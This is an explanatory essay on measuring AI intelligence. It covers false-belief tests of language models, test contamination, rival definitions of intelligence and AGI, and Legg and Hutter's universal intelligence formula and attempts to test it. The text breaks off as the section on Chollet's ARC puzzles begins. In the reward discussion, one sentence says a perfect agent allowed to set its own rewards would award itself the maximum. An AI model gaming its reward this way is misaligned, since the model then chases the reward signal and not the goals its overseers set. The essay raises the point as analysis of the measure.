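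Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave such stories to language models. In an early test, GPT-3.5 got 93% right, matching nine-year-olds, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). The version he published in 2024 used forty new tasks, written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4 was the newer and more capable model, so the three-year drop must have come from the change in the test.

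*How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) quotes one of the stories. Sam finds a bag labeled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-4 correctly answered that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such stories. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as though she believed the bag was full of chocolate. A child who made this mistake would not get credit for understanding Sam's mind, because the child's answer would not depend on what Sam knew.

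Ullman's result is from 2023, and later models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case the models had seen the originals in training. The models passed most of them, and in stories about misleading labels, a transparent container rarely fooled them any more.

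Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of alteration, both in stories about an object being moved. One was again a transparent container. In an example of the other, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower had been on top of the chest, not inside it, so anyone picturing the room would expect Adu to see immediately that it had moved. De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because the change is obvious only to someone who can visualise the scene. If they are right, the division between language and sight appears again here, even though the test is made only of words.

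Other results from 2026 vary with the model. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier false-belief experiment with 41 models whose weights are public. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best model got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people. The models were mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems. The human score is surprisingly low, since the participants were presumably adults and six-year-olds usually solve this problem. But each participant read one passage and completed a sentence, which differs from the task experimenters give children.

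GPT-5, by contrast, scored nearly perfectly on the version in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also showed no curse of knowledge, a bias that makes people who know where an object is think an uninformed character is more likely to look there. It therefore did better than typical adults, and its performance doesn't correspond to any age on a human scale.

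*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), an overview, concludes that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that their performance is brittle. It also describes the best evidence that the models use more than memorised patterns. Researchers looked inside two small models and found separate traces of what a character in a story believed and what was true. When they altered these traces, the models' answers changed, including on other kinds of theory-of-mind task. A model can therefore represent beliefs to some extent and still answer wrongly because of a flower on a chest, and calling it six or nine years old describes neither the ability nor the error.

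### What equal scores would have to mean

Psychologists have a name for the condition that these ages need. Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in two different groups. Formally, the chance of getting any given score depends only on a person's ability and not also on the group the person belongs to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Suppose a school gives arithmetic problems written in English to native speakers and to children who have just arrived in the country. A newcomer who is as good at arithmetic as a native speaker will get a lower score, because some of the problems are hard for the newcomer to read. The condition fails, and when a newcomer and a native speaker get the same score, the newcomer is probably better at arithmetic.

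One way to check whether a test puts children and machines on one scale is to see whether the same questions are hard for both. OPT guessed at random about covered balls, which people who reach the level of a six-year-old on CogLM do not do. GPT-5.4 had nearly perfect memory and very poor visual reasoning, a combination that sixteen-year-olds with an average IQ do not usually have. These are strong signs that the tests do not put children and machines on one scale. Wang and colleagues did establish a high correlation with age among people, but this cannot rule out the problem because it concerns only one of the two groups.

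Li and colleagues found that, across their models, three of the earliest abilities, including knowing that hidden objects persist, were only weakly related to most of the later ones. They conclude that models lack the scaffolding on which children build. But research on Piaget's stages found that children's scores on his tasks are not highly correlated either, so the contrast with children is less sharp than this conclusion suggests. Li and colleagues also had no scores from children to compare with the models' scores.

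Children and language models often take different tests. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) points out that researchers usually test children's understanding of beliefs with picture books but test language models' understanding with text alone. It also notes that earlier comparisons of the two lacked data from children across both ages and tasks, which it set out to supply.

Construct validity is the broader requirement that a test measure the ability it is said to measure. For false-belief tasks, de Haan and colleagues cite the rule that no process easier than reasoning about minds should be enough to pass. Answering with whatever is on the label is such a process. Mitchell gives a medical example, in which a system learned to recognise malignant tumours partly from the presence of a ruler in the photograph, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant tumours. A test can be valid for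 children and invalid for machines if the shortcut is available only to machines.

The simplest way for that to happen is contamination, where the training data includes the questions or close copies of them. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did much better on coding problems published before its training data ended in 2021 than on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. OpenAI had searched the training data for exact matches with its test questions, but such a search misses reworded questions. New questions help, and so do secret ones, like those that Ohlsson and colleagues used under licence. Neither helps much if the question has a familiar form, because a model may have learned the usual answer to that kind of story.

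Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, try to avoid the problem by using games instead of stories. They had 251 people and several language models play repeated games against a computer opponent that anticipated their moves. They then fitted the same mathematical models of decision-making to both groups' choices to see whether people and machines chose their moves in a similar way. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in a game between an employee and an inspecting employer, and did better than people at rock-paper-scissors.

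An older model, GPT-4.1, earned an average of 18.5 in the employer game, while people earned roughly 27. When the researchers asked it to predict the opponent's move before each choice, its average rose to 27.8, no longer distinguishable from the human result. If the game had age norms, that one added instruction would have raised the age assigned to GPT-4.1 by years.

### Using an age to compare one AI system with another

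Ohlsson and colleagues' more modest proposal holds up against many of these objections. If two AI systems take the same test under the same conditions, a developer can learn something by comparing their scores, whether or not either system resembles a child. CogLM's ages put OPT, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same order that most other benchmarks of the time would have.

Norms from children can add information that raw scores lack. ConceptNet earned 20 raw points on both Information and Vocabulary, but for a four-year-old that score is average on Information and well above average on Vocabulary. The researchers could therefore see from the norms that their system was relatively weak on Information. For ranking whole systems, however, the percentage of correct answers is enough, and converting it to an age mainly adds the suggestion that the system is like a child.

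The ranking can also depend on the part of the test and the assumed age. When Shen and colleagues told both agents to act like seven-year-olds, GPT-5.4 had a total IQ of 131 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 116, but Gemini scored 108 in visual and abstract reasoning to GPT-5.4's 70. When both were told to act like ten-year-olds, Gemini had the higher total, 128 to 120.

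## Definitions of intelligence in words, and whether a sharp boundary is needed

A machine can get a score on an IQ test even if nobody has agreed on what intelligence is. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed defining intelligence as whatever the tests test. He admitted that the definition was narrow, but thought that any rigorous discussion of the tests had to start from it. Most others who have defined intelligence have tried to describe what the tests are supposed to detect, and their descriptions differ.

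### What different definitions make essential

In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts for a definition of intelligence, and each gave a different one. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) recount this in *Defining intelligence* but also see some convergence. In 1994, for example, 52 professors signed an editorial by Linda Gottfredson (reprinted in 1997) that defined intelligence by listing abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Gignac and Szodorai object that such a list only gives examples, while a definition should also explain what the examples have in common.

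Other definitions name a single thing. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected more than 70 definitions, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as the ability to adapt to an environment "while working with insufficient knowledge and resources", and François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, says it is essentially the mental activity of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

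These differences affect what counts as intelligent. Some chess programs play endgames perfectly by looking up each position in a complete database. Such a program has a little intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition, because it achieves its goal. It has none by Wang's, because it already has all the knowledge it needs.

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis documented a similar variety in definitions of artificial intelligence in 2018. A later survey found more agreement on individual criteria for intelligence. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers which of ten criteria mattered to their own use of the word. Generalization, meaning success with new kinds of data and situations, was chosen by 86%, while adaptability and reasoning were each chosen by 83%. Only 23% chose having a body. Researchers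 in different fields gave similar answers.

The researchers agreed on the criteria but still disagreed about whether AI met them. For each of the top three criteria, between 54% and 59% of respondents thought the language models of the time lacked it. Overall, 29% agreed that the models were intelligent. When rating a range of animals and machines, respondents placed the models between ants and amoebas. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. But better models would not make researchers agree on what "reasoning" means, and the survey paper acknowledges that this term has no clear definition either.

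### Intelligence and achievement

Gignac and Szodorai define a person's intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perceptual and cognitive processes. For an artificial system, they replace those processes with computational algorithms and keep the rest. The word "maximal" means that an intelligent person who rarely makes an effort to think still counts as intelligent. The word "novel" separates intelligence from achievement and expertise, which people show when they succeed at tasks they have already studied or practised.

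Suppose two models both score 90% on a chemistry exam. Model A's developers trained it on thousands of past questions, including close copies of this exam's questions, while model B's developers left exam questions out of its training data. Both then take a test about an imaginary world with different chemical laws, which the examiner explains at the start. Model A scores 30% and model B 75%. In Gignac and Szodorai's terms, model A's exam result showed achievement, and the second test gives much better evidence of intelligence. A student who only wants help with old exam papers could still use either model.

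The distinction is harder to apply to real models because, as the false-belief stories showed, a developer can't easily tell what is new to a system trained on much of the web. In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence supported artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence. That conclusion is out of date, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's internal model could not have copied its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, since nobody had solved it before.

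### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that scientists who make a vague everyday concept exact are replacing it with a new one. He held that the replacement can be more or less satisfactory but not true or false, so it is a mistake to ask which definition is correct. He called this kind of replacement explication and proposed four criteria for judging it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, 2026) applies them to six definitions of intelligence, beginning with Boring's.

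| Criterion | What it requires | How Boring's definition does |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The new concept fits most cases where people used the old one | Poorly, since it leaves out animals, infants and anyone who can't take the test |
| Exactness | The rules for using it are precise | Well, unless testers write separate IQ tests for AI and give the term two meanings |
| Fruitfulness | It helps scientists to state general laws | Well for people, but doubtfully for AI, because developers can train a system on each subtest |
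| Simplicity | It is as simple as the other three allow | Less well than it seems to, because the score combines many subtests |

Carnap allowed a new concept to differ from the one it replaced. People once called whales fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excludes whales because it was more useful to them. He did insist that a new concept be fruitful, meaning that laws connect it with other things. Some psychologists had defined a quantity by an exact test, then given it up because they found no such laws. Simplicity mattered least and served mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equally good.

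The other five definitions that Joseph Chen considers are solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. He prefers prediction, but finds it does not explain how a prediction leads to useful behaviour. He therefore proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

He considers this the most satisfactory definition for comparing people with AI. But Carnap's criteria include no exact rule for weighing similarity against fruitfulness, so someone with different priorities could rank the definitions differently without making a mistake. Anyone applying the proposal to a language model must also decide what counts as a benefit to the model.

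### Blurred edges and rival meanings

The criterion of similarity assumes that there is only one everyday concept for a definition to resemble. Carnap concluded that rival definitions of probability described two different concepts. One is how strongly the evidence supports a statement, and the other is how often something happens in the long run. Suppose a coin is bent so that it lands on one side 70% of the time, and nobody knows which side. The probability of heads is 50% in the first sense, but either 70% or 30% in the second.

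A word with rival meanings like these is ambiguous, which is different from being vague. "Adult" is vague because people can argue about whether a seventeen-year-old is one, even though a forty-year-old clearly is and a five-year-old clearly isn't. A government can settle the argument by choosing a legal age, without affecting the clear cases. Choosing a threshold doesn't settle arguments about an ambiguous word, because people will apply the threshold to different quantities.

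One way to tell the two faults apart is to consider more extreme cases. If a word is only vague, people stop arguing about whether it applies once a case is far enough from the word's boundary. The table shows this test applied to four of the definitions above, with GPT-3 as the example of an early language model.

| Definition of intelligence | Pocket calculator | Chess engine | GPT-3 | Adult person |
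|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an IQ test (Boring) | Can't take the test | Can't take the test | Can take the verbal parts | Has a score |
| Achieving goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | A trace | A little | Some | Much more |
| Adapting with too little knowledge and resources (Wang) | No | Not while it plays | Only within a conversation | Yes |
| Forming concepts and reasoning with them (Feser) | No | No | No | Yes |

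Everyone accepts that a person has intelligence. Modern chess engines beat every human player, but people still disagree about whether the engines have any intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI has reached human-level intelligence. They class calculators and chess programs as "narrow" intelligences. Feser replies that such programs only mimic intelligence.

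If intelligence means achieving goals, GPT-3 looks like a borderline case. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable, so it is a much clearer case by that definition. Feser would call neither intelligent, because he thinks no program of this kind understands anything, however well it performs. "Intelligent" is therefore ambiguous as well as vague.

AGI has the same problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three influential definitions and concludes that they describe three different quantities, rather than giving three estimates of one. The paper also uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It finds that the claim is true only under definitions based on task performance, and false under those based on levels of capability, a psychological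 profile or efficient learning. The claim can't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing workers, and a sixth position rejects the yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so others might reach different verdicts.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless the speaker specifies the mix of tasks, how to judge performance and what resources the system may use. For instance, a system might do many kinds of office work well but be very bad at housework, and a claim of AGI that doesn't specify the tasks leaves unclear which kind of work counts.

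### The argument in *Nature*

The *Nature* authors accept that general intelligence has no exact boundary and argue that current AI has it anyway. As Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* present it, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It requires breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.

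2. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but there are clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it.

3. No person is perfect or has mastered every field, so general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery.

4. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines in the same way.

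5. The best language models show enough of this behaviour. They converse well enough to pass for human, and they perform at an expert level in several fields. Revolutionary discoveries would be stronger evidence still, but few people make any.

6. What the models lack is inessential. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so a system can be intelligent without moving. The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when somebody asked it a question, so a system need not set its own goals.

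The paper concludes that current language models have general intelligence. To support the claim about conversation, Johnson cites a March 2025 test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

The second premise is a good answer to anyone who demands a sharp boundary. We can recognise a forty-year-old as an adult without knowing on which day a child becomes one. But the premise deals only with vagueness. Agreeing on a clear case of intelligence, such as people, doesn't help us choose between the four definitions in the table, because people are intelligent by all of them.

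One paper deliberately avoids stipulating a definition of intelligence and works from cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one reader compared "intelligence" to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of "game", a word people use without trouble though no single definition covers every game. The reader then imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. The pastime is entertaining but involves no choices or strategy, and past usage of the word "game" doesn't settle whether it is one. Language models may be a similar case, since their answers resemble people's but they produce them differently.

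### Feser's objection and other replies

Feser makes three complaints about the definition in the first premise. He considers it circular, because a "cognitive" task is usually one that requires intelligence. He also considers it too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal. A miner using that definition could not prove he had found gold rather than pyrite, and by the same reasoning the *Nature* authors can't show that a model has intelligence rather than a good imitation of it. Finally, he thinks they mistake the effects of intelligence, such as ability in mathematics and language, for its essence.

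The authors could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks, and they partly do so when they name mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. The complaint about breadth is harder to answer, because they need some reason to treat behaviour as enough for intelligence. But Feser's definition has a corresponding weakness. One of his readers asked whether any specific behaviour requires intelligence and will therefore always be beyond computers. Another replied that the question missed the point, since no performance, however impressive, would amount to understanding. If that is Feser's position, no test score could count for or against his claim.

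The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, uses a thought experiment to argue against defining intelligence as behaviour alone. A large enough table could list a suitable reply to everything a person might type. It would pass any typed test, but only by looking up replies. Such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin replies that its size is irrelevant, and he is right that the example refutes the definition.

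The table is a weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence. No real computer could hold it, so a program that answers a wide range of new questions must be doing something other than looking up complete replies. Maudlin responds that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being so large, and gives language models as an example. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the *Nature* authors deny.

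In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the fourth premise. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism explains what the models do, so there is no need to invoke intelligence. But knowing how developers trained a model doesn't tell anyone how it solves a particular problem. Applied to people, the argument would also have the odd consequence that a complete account of the brain would remove the reason for calling anyone intelligent.

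Other critics use a definition that an AI system could be shown to meet. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, which high benchmark scores do not establish. They cite a comparison in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed on how to classify the sources, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a useful objection to the fifth premise because researchers can test whether later models still answer confidently on thin evidence.

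However, some of their evidence is now less convincing. They played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems had remained unsolved through obscurity rather than difficulty. That explanation doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem.

The philosopher Daniel Story found an inconsistency between the first premise and the sixth. The *Nature* article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it an anthropocentric bias to require a body. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, it is one that humans can do and a system without a body can't. The article requires only "almost all" tasks, which could answer this objection, but applying that standard requires a way to count tasks and decide how many a system can miss. *Turing cycles* (2026) avoids counting tasks by treating human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities,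 so its answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

### Whether the definition keeps moving

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of changing the definition whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this charge. In *Winter Garden*, Robin Sloan imagines going back to when OpenAI researchers had just published an early paper on language models, and showing them the models of 2026. Sloan is sure they would call these models AGI, and asks why they don't say so today. Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead accuse the people announcing AGI of weakening a standard that had been stable for years.

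Changing a test can be fair. In 2014 some judges took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a person, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute to conversational tricks and gullible judges. People who then wanted a harder test had learned that the old one was a poor way to detect intelligence, but their idea of intelligence had not changed. Sloan's researchers could offer a similar defense if they had assumed in 2020 that any system that could do expert work would also be reliable at simple things.

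A new requirement for intelligence is harder to defend if people would also fail it. According to Johnson, the *Nature* article criticizes industry leaders for demanding perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual person before calling them intelligent. Critics can guard against this charge by stating in advance what result would change their minds, and people who announce AGI can likewise state what result would make them withdraw the claim.

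Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think the original goal was generality and machines have reached it. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compare the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose in a way earlier machines were not. Later computers improved on its speed, memory and reliability, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect later AI to improve on the first language models in the same way.

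The comparison captures how a language model differs from a chess engine. It helps less in deciding whether a language model is general enough, because "general-purpose" has an exact meaning for computers. Turing showed that a single machine, given a description of any other machine of the same kind, can carry out that machine's computations. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also writing on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have applied this idea of universality to intelligence. Legg and Hutter make the best case he knows of for a universal kind of intelligence.

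## Intelligence as success across all possible environments

Legg and Hutter make their measure of intelligence universal by judging a system on how well it would do in every environment that a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns their verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. This required a way to set goals for any system and a way to combine infinitely many results into one score.

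### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. Its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a number, called the reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward differs between environments. Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason dog trainers use treats, which is that many systems can't understand instructions.

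One of their examples is a game in which somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the time, and always guessing none or always guessing two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The player is the agent, the coins and the person tossing them are the environment, and the money is the reward.

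In the formal version, an agent's total reward in any environment must be between 0 and 1, however long it stays there. Its expected reward, meaning its average total over many fresh starts, is therefore also between 0 and 1.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers, but its next number is 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they implicitly test whether people prefer the simpler rule. Giving simple environments more weight likewise favours agents that look for simple rules first.

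To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list of results would reproduce them. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The full definition is:

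Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected reward in it. The sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on total reward. The result, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it does well only at chess. A basic learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. Looking ahead raises the score further. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting and nothing for climbing, but sliding down on the next turn brings sixteen times the reward of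 resting on that turn. A program that considers only the next reward will usually rest, while one that considers the next two will climb. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected future reward, given everything it has observed and the formula's weights. AIXI can't be built exactly, because no computer could carry out its calculations.

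### How another reference machine reverses a ranking

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter calculate complexity relative to a reference machine, which amounts to a choice of language. Suppose there are only three environments, two agents and two reference machines. Agent A is good at repeating a signal, and agent B is good at climbing the slide and sorting a list. The second reference machine has a built-in instruction for sorting but needs a longer program for repetition.

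| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Complexity and weight on machine 1 | Complexity and weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Climbing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Sorting | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

On machine 1, agent A is more intelligent:

A: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525

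B: 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.400

On machine 2, agent B is:

A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.2625

B: 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.625

Neither agent has changed, and no complexity has changed by more than two bits. Mathematicians often ignore such differences because switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when the shortest program is a million bits long. But a two-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of four, and the environments with the shortest programs dominate the sum. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight.

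Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be. For any agent, they construct an environment in which the agent's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so the agent scores at most 0.001, while agents that begin with a different action score at least 0.999. This works even against a version of AIXI built for a different machine. Conversely, every computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

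Defenders of the measure could exclude such a contrived machine as unnatural, but they would then have to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to do so, based on how briefly machines can simulate one another, failed. Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Researchers could agree on a machine by convention, and everyone who used it would get the same ranking. The measure would then be exact, but it would depend on a choice that researchers can't derive from the idea of intelligence.

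### Uncomputable scores, past experience and given goals

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test, and compare their definition to that of randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of checks can rule out every regularity. If they instead defined randomness as passing certain checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but anyone who claims that a system has reached a certain level needs a score, or at least an estimate with known error bounds.

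Another objection is that the formula ignores how much experience an agent had before the test. The score does reflect how fast an agent learns during the test, since a slow learner misses rewards along the way. But if two agents both score 0.6, the formula rates them equally even if one practised for ten games beforehand and the other for a billion. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills would distinguish them.

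Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computational efficiency out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They also accept that an enormous table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments. Leike and Hutter show that a table of AIXI's first moves can score almost as well as AIXI if it covers enough moves that later rewards hardly matter. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone, so anyone who accepts his argument must also reject Legg and Hutter's formula. Maudlin's example follows the same idea.

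Knowledge of one particular environment adds little to a system's universal intelligence score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, whereas Google's self-driving system starts with a good deal. AIXI still scores higher because it does better in environments unrelated to driving. A high score is therefore a poor guide to how useful a system would be when it first starts a particular job.

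Finally, the formula takes goals as given. The environment supplies the rewards, so an agent gets no credit for working out what is worth doing. Legg and Hutter concede that the rewards belong in a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the environment. They don't let the agent set its own rewards because the perfect agent could then award itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. That is a sound reason for a tester to control the rewards, but the resulting measure is incomplete for anyone who considers choosing good goals part of intelligence.

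### Attempts to turn the definition into a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to design a usable test for any system, including people, animals and machines of any speed. They called it an anytime test because the examiner could stop it at any moment and still have a score, which would grow more accurate the longer the test ran. Picking environments according to Legg and Hutter's weights would have worked poorly because the simplest would come up repeatedly. Many would also be useless for comparing agents, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore required that an agent's actions could always affect its later rewards, gave complex environments more weight, and adapted the difficulty to the agent.

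*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tried a simplified version, without the adaptive part. Each player moved among three to nine connected cells on a screen. Two other symbols moved in a repeating pattern, one leaving rewards and the other penalties, and the player had to work out which was which. Twenty PhD students and university staff each made 350 moves over seven rounds. Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989 that estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation, played the same rounds.

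On a scale from −1 to 1, where random moves average 0, the people scored 0.237 and the Q-learning algorithm scored 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers did not think Q-learning was as intelligent as the people, and concluded that the test was probably not general enough. The conditions also favoured the algorithm. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) reports that the researchers had chosen the algorithm's settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 practice sessions each, while most of the people did not understand how the exercises worked until halfway through. The people could also make little use of what they already knew about the world, which normally helps them with a new problem.

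Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols, and used each program as an environment. Each extra bit in a program halves its chance of being generated, so this method approximates the formula's weights without anyone having to calculate an environment's complexity. They discarded programs that took too long to respond, and ran most agents in 10,000 environments per test.

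With 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected. From lowest to highest, they were an agent that moved at random, which scored zero; a program that tracked only the average reward of each action; three increasingly sophisticated learning algorithms; and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI learned too slowly to stay first. The length of the test therefore partly determined which agent counted as most intelligent.

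Small changes to the BF machine made little difference to the results. This is some evidence that an ordinary reference machine can rank simple agents sensibly, and is compatible with Leike and Hutter's proof that bad machines exist. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine and tested no people.

### A scale without a human mark

Universal intelligence is a number between 0 and 1, and no point on that scale corresponds to a toddler or a PhD. A large gap in the scores need not mark a natural boundary between stages either. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine on which no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999, but that gap comes from the heavy weight the machine gives to one environment and is unrelated to how minds develop.

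Marking "human-level" on the scale requires a human score, and none exists for the full measure. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments but did not know how they would do in complex ones. They suspected that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses. The nearest thing to a human score is the 0.237 from the simplified test, and setting the human-level boundary there would classify Q-learning as human-level.

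Matching a score to an age is harder still. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reject the idea of an IQ for machines because a person's IQ comes from comparing them with others of the same species at the same stage of development, and AI systems have no such group. An exact definition is therefore not enough to say what stage a system has reached. Even if everyone accepted this formula and agreed on a reference machine, a score of 0.4 would not put a system at the level of a high-school student unless someone had given high-school students the same test.

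## Intelligence as efficient learning, and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought that a measure of intelligence should account for how much practice a system has already had, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He also published a set of puzzles to test for it. The best AI systems scored below 1% on the third version when it appeared in March 2026, and one had scored 100% by November.

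### How developers can buy skill

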